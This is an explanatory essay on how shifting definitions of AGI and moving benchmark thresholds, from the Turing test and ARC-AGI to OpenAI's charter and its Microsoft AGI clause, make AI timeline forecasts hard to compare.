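# How moving capability thresholds distort AI timelines and risk forecasts

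## What a forecast of general AI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broadly human-level ability across many kinds of work. Several companies say they intend to build it, but forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will succeed. Much of that disagreement is about how fast the technology will improve and what might slow it down, but some of it arises because forecasters mean different things by AGI. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the term as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even projects that last for months. OpenAI's charter instead requires AI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", with no exception for physical work. People have changed requirements like these many times, sometimes making them harder to meet and sometimes easier, and a forecast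 date can move as a result.

### Timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability. People often give it as a single number ("I have a ten-year timeline"), but the underlying belief is a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely the event is at each date. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, users answer a "when" question by shaping such a curve with a slider. Three dates usually summarize the curve. The forecaster gives the event a 25% chance of happening by the lower quartile, a 50% chance by the median, and a 75% chance by the upper quartile.

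In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts when AGI would arrive (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The typical expert thought that, if AGI arrives this century, there is a 25% chance it arrives by 2039 (the lower quartile), a 50% chance by 2050 (the median) and a 75% chance by 2065 (the upper quartile).

The experts gave those dates on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts. Still, "experts expect AGI in 2050" is a loose reading of what the experts said.

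*What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, explains why the median is used instead of the average. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that AGI never arrives has to include an infinitely distant date in the average, which makes the average infinite or meaningless. The median is still a finite date as long as the chance of "never" is below one half.

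The most likely year, where the curve peaks, can also mislead. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is well known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo was forecasting top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the time of the essay, his curve peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of TED-AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks that no single year sums up such a curve and that most audiences treat a named year as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

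### Thresholds, and how to check them

These curves can be interpreted only once someone specifies the event being forecast. The threshold is the level of performance at which the milestone counts as reached. Operationalisation means turning a vague idea into conditions that people can check. When those conditions decide a forecasting question, forecasters call them its resolution criteria. Metaculus, which compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because two careful readers could watch the same events and disagree about the answer. Its example of a good question asks about the country's score in the 2050 edition of a named report on political freedom, which anyone can look up.

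"When will AGI arrive?" looks much more like the bad question. Metaculus addresses this by defining "the first general AI system" with four tests, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the wording in force in February 2026. A single system must get through a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI. It must also assemble a complicated model car, given a suitable robot body and written instructions, average at least 90% on a large exam covering many subjects, and reach a pass mark on a set of programming problems.

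Critics have called this operationalisation both too strict and too lenient. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review by a careers organisation, faults it as too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes it as a lower bar than many common definitions. The study adds that any forecasting platform has to narrow its target to something checkable, which probably makes its dates earlier than those of expert surveys. Both criticisms can hold, because exams and a two-hour chat demand far less than most paid work, while a system that could do every office job would still fail if it could not build the car.

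The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question instead resolves when more than half of its panel agrees that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists. Some forecasters set no conditions. The *State of AI Report 2026*, for example, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

A vague threshold has some merit, though. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan to walk through it, even though none of them will be able to say which step took them into it. Some forecasters use a precise threshold instead and predict the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord objects that the answer then depends on the last 1%, which may include jobs that society reserves for humans for reasons of legal responsibility. His case for vagueness seems right for planning a career or a research programme.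 But a vague threshold is less useful for comparing a forecast from 2020 with one from 2026, because nobody can tell whether the threshold moved in between.

### Tasks and occupations

Many thresholds refer to human tasks or occupations. A task is a single work activity, such as checking an invoice. An occupation is a job made up of many tasks, such as bookkeeping.

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks and AI can do nine of them better than the bookkeeper can. The tenth is phoning customers who haven't paid and persuading them to pay. AI then meets a threshold of 90% of tasks but not one that requires it to do the whole occupation, and the firm still employs a bookkeeper. The percentage also depends on how tasks are counted, since a task that takes three days a week and one that takes ten minutes a month could each count as one.

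The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI sets a threshold for both occupations and tasks. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it. A system that falls short in even one of these occupations therefore doesn't qualify, though it can fall short on up to a tenth of those tasks in each. Someone who remembered only "90% of tasks" would have a much easier threshold in mind.

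### Existing, deployed, transforming

Forecasters can agree on what a system must be able to do and still predict different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists when a system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects become measurable at scale, in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when transformation will begin. In the RAND example, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

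For example, a company might have a system in 2030 that meets the researcher's definition but not sell it until 2032, for legal or security reasons. Its customers would then have to connect the system to their records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and reorganise jobs designed around people. They might do this so slowly and unevenly that national employment figures show no dramatic change until 2045. Neither forecaster would have made an error or learned anything that should change the other's mind.

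A gap of fifteen years would not be unusual by historical standards. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also warn against relying on the comparison, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a firm around one, so the ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about the whole gap. Still, someone who expects a short gap disagrees with the economist about how fast economies change, not about what AGI means.

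Forecasting questions set their thresholds at different points between a system's existence and its deployment. Metaculus asks when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which requires little more than that the system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour, which is partway to deployment.

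### How a threshold moves

A threshold can move because somebody rewrites its definition. Suppose a library gives a badge to every child who reads twenty books in a summer, then one year changes the rule to twenty books or audiobooks. More children earn badges, but nobody can tell from the number of badges whether children are reading more than before. Limiting AGI to non-physical work, when an earlier definition covered all work, is the same kind of change.

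A threshold can also move when its wording stays the same but the test for it changes. If driving examiners drop parallel parking and add motorway driving, different people will pass, even though the law still requires new drivers to be "competent". Similarly, testing whether an AI "can converse like a human" might involve a five-minute chat with a casual stranger or two hours with a hostile judge.

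A threshold can also move when its wording and test stay the same but the world they refer to changes. A car that was faster than most cars on the road in 1960 would probably not be faster than most cars today. "Most economically valuable work" has the same weakness, because it refers to whatever work people pay for in the year the forecast is judged. This kind of movement is easy to miss because the wording doesn't change.

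Some forecasters put a date in the definition to keep the threshold from moving. The LessWrong post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* rejects "AGI" as too vague and lists alternatives, including the automation of some fraction of the cognitive tasks of 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute compares machines with human performance in 2025, but its cost condition has no date. If wages rose, a machine that had been too expensive could meet that condition without any change in its abilities or running cost.

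### When the date moves

Forecast dates can move both later and earlier. The users' median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025 and had moved to April 2033 by February 2026. By about the middle of 2026, it was November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036.

Some revisions clearly reflect new evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team in the world. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, one of the group, had given even odds of that happening before 2029. Both forecasts were for the same capability, and the main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress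 about twice as fast as its historical rate. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of results and found that most people had expected slower progress. Forecasters who find that they underestimated progress have a good reason to move their dates earlier.

But Lifland and colleagues also gave a separate forecast for TED-AI, with a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028. A journalist who wrote "AGI" for the superhuman researcher one month and for TED-AI the next could report that the forecast had slipped, although nobody had changed their mind. Perfect definitions would not make everyone agree, either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A forecast date may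 change because of new information about AI, a change in what is being forecast, or both, and the date alone does not show which.

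## What happened when machines passed tests of general intelligence

Researchers proposed tests of machine intelligence decades before Metaculus wrote its four. Machines have now passed most of the famous tests, and after nearly every pass people asked for a harder one.

According to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whenever a machine acquires an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people decide that the ability was mechanical all along and redefine "real intelligence" to exclude it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* summarises his explanation. Researchers call this pattern the AI effect. A rival explanation is that people had assumed only a generally intelligent machine could pass the test, and learned otherwise when a machine that plainly wasn't generally intelligent passed it.

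A harder test would follow under either explanation, so its appearance doesn't favor one over the other. The machine's other abilities, and what the test's designers had said a pass would show, are more informative. If the designers never claimed that their test was sufficient to show general intelligence, they haven't changed their standard by writing a harder one.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

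Turing came closer than most later authors to saying that passing his test would be enough to show intelligence. According to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), he reasoned that if a machine could imitate a person on any subject, nobody would have good grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He did not think a machine had to pass to count as intelligent, since it might think in a way quite unlike a person's.

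The date when a machine first passed the Turing test depends on the rules. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4, using the best of several prompts, convinced judges that it was human in more than 40% of games, above the 30% implied by Turing's forecast. The following year, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, close to what guessing would produce, although they recognised real people as human 67% of the time. Each judge in those experiments talked to only one partner. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-participant game that Turing had described. Judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73% of the time.

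Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turns the user's own sentences into questions. Judges took it for the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (21%), which was given no persona. GPT-4o could write software and answer questions about law or medicine, which ELIZA could not. Their similar scores show that the test measures how human a machine seems in a short chat, which depends heavily on the machine's instructions.

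That result favours the rival explanation, and so does the timing of the complaints. Critics rejected the test as a measure of intelligence long before any machine passed it. Scientific American's observation that the 2025 pass "barely made the news" is weak evidence of an AI effect, because many researchers had already stopped considering the test decisive.

Newer versions of the Turing test are stricter. Metaculus requires two hours of hostile questioning. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which the judge can design any experience and doesn't reveal it in advance.

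### Chess

Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that a skilful chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. He left the choice open. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. It could do nothing except play chess. A year earlier, as chess programs approached Kasparov's level, Hofstadter had said he no longer believed that chess required thought. So the person best known for describing the AI effect is a good example of it. But his change of mind was also reasonable, because Deep Blue was exactly the kind of program he had guessed could not exist.

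Go then replaced chess as the game for AI to master, until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the best players between 2015 and 2017. *AGI Progress Report* argues that some people mistook AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-show winner Watson for stronger AI than they were. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, critics increasingly wanted AI that could handle a broad range of tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" that same year.

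### Ambiguous sentences and exams

In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense made of sentence pairs that they called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase. The researchers argued that a machine that could answer such questions reliably would very probably be thinking.

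By 2019, language models were answering more than 90% of Winograd schemas correctly. WinoGrande, a much larger set, then filtered out sentences in which word associations gave the answer away. A model that scored 90% on the original schemas scored 79% on the new ones, while people scored 94%. Some of the earlier success had apparently come from patterns in the wording. Levesque and colleagues had made a strong claim for their test, so asking for more did raise the threshold, but the drop in accuracy was a good reason to raise it.

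Exam-style benchmarks have usually come with more modest claims. MMLU, a 2020 benchmark covering 57 subjects, was meant to find gaps in models' knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which followed in 2025 with much harder questions, states that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 57.2% on it with tools, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Replacing the older exam with the newer one made top marks harder to get, but top marks on either exam were never supposed to mean AGI.

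Exams can also mislead because people and machines have different mixtures of abilities. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. A person who does that can almost certainly also remember last week's conversation, but long-term memory was among the worst areas for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper measures models against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%.

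Forecasters have combined several of these tests into a single threshold. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a Metaculus question that requires one AI to pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices. Passing all of these tests with one machine would be much harder than passing each with a different machine.

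### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a machine learns new tasks. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' spending limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. Chollet said at the time that o3 was not AGI. His threshold was meant to keep moving for as long as people could invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and he would accept that AGI had arrived when nobody could.

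ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle, and people averaged 60%, but a publicly released version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%. Little of what had worked on the first set worked on this one. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, and ARC-AGI-3 came out the following month.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score comes from a different harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes back its moves and controls its memory.

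In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The other harness uses an adapter that preserves this reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning ARC Prize allowed. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning was allowed, and never below 96.7% with the adapter.

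It isn't clear which score is fairer. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that has to rely on its notes has a handicap that human players didn't. But a common harness lets ARC Prize compare models on equal terms, and the organisation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It plans to publish both scores from now on.

Suppose two people had bet in March 2026 on when an AI would first score 90% on ARC-AGI-3, without specifying a harness. One could say this happened on 3 September 2026, when ARC Prize published Astra's results. The other could say that the same model, playing the same games, had missed by 27 points. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted that day that the benchmark was "now saturated", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%.

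Comparisons over time can also mislead when scores come from different harnesses. Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?* compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 without mentioning harnesses. If the earlier models used the standard harness, the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. The jump would still be large, but smaller than the article implies.

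ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the point after Astra's results. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After testing about 500 members of the public, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. However, "any skill" covers far more than these games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the games measure "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Because ARC Prize had given its warning in advance, it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI in September.

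### FrontierMath and the list of old tests

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Epoch had always presented FrontierMath as a test of mathematical ability, not general intelligence. The natural next demand is for problems that no human has solved. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said an internal model had produced the proof and Astra had formalised and verified it.

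AGI Society, a research organisation, points out that the model that found the proof was more capable than Astra, so the discovery does not show what Astra can do. The society published a comparison of Astra's results against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It appeared on 10 September 2026, after Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had each said that AGI was here. The tests range from Turing's game to the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain, and include making coffee and holding down a job.

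For Turing's game, the society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models. Their results are a reasonable guide to what Astra could do, though GPT-4o's 21% shows that a newer model can do worse than an older one when given different instructions. Astra's own test scores ranged widely, from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also notes that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence, and it concludes that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." A list could show a pass for every test even if no single machine had passed them all.

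### How much the AI effect explains

Good evidence supports the rival explanation for chess and Winograd schemas. Deep Blue could only play chess, and models that did well on the original schemas did worse once the easy clues were gone. The case for the AI effect is strongest when people demand more of machines than they would of a person. Scientific American's article complains that AI now has to do PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market. Very few people can do even one of these, yet nobody doubts that people who can't have general intelligence.

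People also overlook passed tests for reasons unrelated to protecting human pride. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median forecast of 2027 for a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although the program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019. Alexander found that the same researchers put five milestones between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT reached all five about three months later. He suspects that many respondents named a distance that sounded reasonable. A forecast that puts an old achievement in the future may therefore reflect only inattention, not a raised standard.

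### Ten tasks chosen in advance

One way to prevent arguments over whether the goalposts have moved is to write the criteria down before anyone can meet them. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, did this in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and sets out their agreement that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

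Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Writing sound legal briefs without inventing cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code both need an expert. The remaining four tasks are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

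An AI that managed all the ordinary and expert tasks would therefore score only six, and would need two of the elite tasks to reach eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That's a fair criticism of anyone who treats a score below eight as proof that AGI has not arrived, but the bet only makes eight passes strong evidence for generality and leaves open what seven would mean. This distinction is easily lost. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a description of what a well-educated adult can do, even though it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

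Even these criteria have moved a little. Marcus had earlier proposed cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the bet leaves out physical tasks, partly so that it wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. Marcus and Brundage later made the mathematics task easier after a mathematician, Daniel Litt, raised concerns about it. An AI now has to convert proofs from 20 papers and get all 20 right, but the papers must build on mathematics already available in checkable form, or close to it. *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* says that Marcus's own goalposts have not moved. His general definition (flexible intelligence as resourceful and reliable as a human's) has stayed the same, but the tests he attaches to it have changed.

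Forecasters initially expected Marcus to win. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance, based on 54 forecasters. On the day Astra was released, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks.

That count is now three months old, and at least two of the tasks look closer to completion than it suggests. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 shows much of the ability that the video-game task requires, although the task covers "almost any" new game and ARC-AGI-3 contains only simple turn-based ones. Astra also checked the Navier–Stokes proof, which is relevant to the mathematics task, but that task involves twenty papers from different fields rather than one proof.

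Marcus was also counting demonstrated successes, while the bet depends on what is feasible. Its judges may credit a task that nobody has attempted, as long as they think AI could do it with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They may also take months after the deadline to decide.

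## How companies and researchers rewrote the definition of AGI

Marcus and Brundage needed ten tasks, a deadline and a budget to define their bet, and they still had to amend one of the tasks. Most written definitions of AGI are a single sentence. Changing a few words can make the threshold much easier or harder to meet, and people can disagree about what each word means.

### From Gubrud to a research community

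Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. His definition, which METR quotes, covers AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. They must also be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. This requirement allows almost no exceptions, but a system only has to be usable in these roles and doesn't have to outperform a person.

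The term AGI caught on only after about 2002. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, needed a title for a book about machines with broad intelligence, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The name distinguished their goal from "narrow" AI, meaning programs built for one purpose, but it didn't specify what a machine had to do to qualify. Goertzel told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that people who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s were treated as cranks. He also said that "the human level is an arbitrary point", because his group always expected machines to go past it.

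A definition of AGI that requires only generality sets a lower threshold than Gubrud's. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses this definition. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, and he concludes that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Other veterans of the field disagree. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need, and Goertzel finds that Astra still lacks a creative spark.

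### The charter's definition

In the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires less breadth than Gubrud's definition, which covers "essentially any" work rather than "most". But it sets a higher standard of performance, because the systems have to be better than people and not merely usable in their place. It also drops the comparison with the brain, so a machine that works nothing like a brain could qualify.

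OpenAI has kept this wording for eight years, but each part of it leaves something undecided.

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify a length of time. It could describe an assistant that spends a few minutes booking a flight unaided or an employee who runs a project for months. IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), a Chinese news report, takes the phrase to mean completing a fairly complete chain of work alone. That's a sensible reading, but it isn't in the charter. The charter also doesn't mention supervision, although most professionals have someone checking their work. And because "systems" is plural, a thousand specialised machines might count together.

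"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed, cost or reliability, and the humans could be average workers or the best in the field. Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, but that Astra does it faster. Astra therefore outperforms him if speed counts, but may not if only quality does.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify half of what. In a hypothetical economy, 60 shop assistants earn $30,000 each and 40 engineers earn $80,000 each. An AI that outperforms all the engineers but none of the shop assistants would miss the threshold if it were measured by number of workers, because engineers are only 40% of the workforce. It would meet the threshold if it were measured by wages, because engineers earn $3.2 million of the $5 million total, or 64%.

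"Economically valuable" seems to exclude unpaid work, so childcare would count when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. The charter also doesn't specify whether to measure value by wages, by what customers pay, or by how much worse off everyone would be if the work stopped. These measures can differ enormously. For example, refuse collectors earn modest wages, but a city would become unpleasant within a week if they stopped working.

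Definitions also change when people repeat them from memory. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's threshold as performing "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". The charter refers to work rather than tasks, doesn't contain the word "cognitive", and requires outperforming people rather than matching them. Each difference makes the threshold easier to meet. Someone who read only Fortune's version could reasonably forecast an earlier date for AGI than someone who read the charter, even if they agreed about everything else.

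### Definitions from 2023 to 2025

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on OpenAI's website. The company added the new phrase to its mission page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, but left the charter in place, so it had two definitions.

Altman's wording differs from the charter's, but it isn't clearly harder or easier to meet. A system that only answers questions might be generally smarter than humans without being autonomous, and a tireless but rather dull one might outperform people at most jobs without being smarter than they are. The newer wording is harder to check, because governments collect statistics on work and wages but nobody collects them on being "generally smarter". Altman may not have wanted a precise threshold, since he calls the first AGI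 "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in the same essay. Altman (2026) later restated the company's mission in *Our principles*, using "AGI" twice without defining it.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, tried to make the continuum usable with *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A chess engine can be Superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT was general but Emerging when the framework came out.

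The researchers thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had previously meant by the term. That threshold is easier to meet than the charter's because the framework covers only non-physical tasks, treats autonomy separately, and counts what a system could do even if no one has deployed it. The framework helps forecasters by letting them specify which level they mean. But it also gave the name "Emerging AGI" to chatbots that already existed, so anyone who drops the adjective can claim that AGI arrived in 2023.

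Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoided the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead about "powerful AI", which would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It would work through a computer as a remote employee does, carrying out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and its developer could run millions of copies. An AI that was only as good as the median accountant, lawyer and programmer would count as Competent AGI but fall far short of Amodei's threshold. News stories still list his forecasts alongside other people's forecasts of AGI.

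In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues lowered the required level of ability again with *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. Their standard is "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", far below the level of a Nobel laureate. They measure ten areas taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model psychologists use of how human mental abilities group together. The areas include reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the score.

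Equal weighting produces odd results. A system with perfect marks in nine areas but no ability to store new memories would score 90%, even though it would have to relearn its job every day. A well-educated deaf adult would also fall short of 100%. The threshold requires a lower level of ability than Amodei's, but it is harder to meet in another way, because great strength in mathematics can't make up for a weakness elsewhere. The percentage also doesn't measure time, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that developers had 43% of the work left.

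In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that DeepMind's levels, the ten areas and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns capture three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. Aguilera Briones also took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against different families of definition. The claim passed only under definitions that measured task performance, and failed on DeepMind's levels, the ten areas and learning efficiency. Under economic definitions like the charter's, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date. But the exercise illustrates how people can agree about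 what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Microsoft's AGI clause

A great deal of money depended on one definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this clause through the companies' public statements.

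For years, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. An early declaration could have freed the company from Microsoft, its largest partner, and even the possibility of one was useful in negotiations. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, wanted any declaration to come late and reportedly worried that OpenAI would make one prematurely. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and computing power, so declaring AGI to get free of Microsoft would have been risky.

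In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies included a financial test for AGI, under which OpenAI's systems had to be able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to a test much like the charter's, outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. The accounts differ on whether the systems must actually generate the profits. The passage Willison reproduces requires "the ability to generate" them, which somebody could judge from a business plan, while The Decoder's summary requires the profits themselves, which would take years of financial results to establish. At the time, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

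Adding the profit test made the threshold harder to meet in practice, and it also changed what the threshold measured. A company can make large profits without AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly by selling advertisements. A developer could also build a superhuman system, give it away and earn nothing from it. But the test makes sense as a commercial term, because it kept OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off before OpenAI's technology could at least repay the early investors in full. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested another economic test, which was 10% annual growth in the world economy. That test would also put AGI a long way off, which suited Microsoft, although it is close to what many economists mean by transformation.

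OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a for-profit company and stood to lose up to $10 billion if it didn't do so by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article from The Verge. Microsoft used this leverage to win concessions. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and it could pursue AGI on its own. It also received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion.

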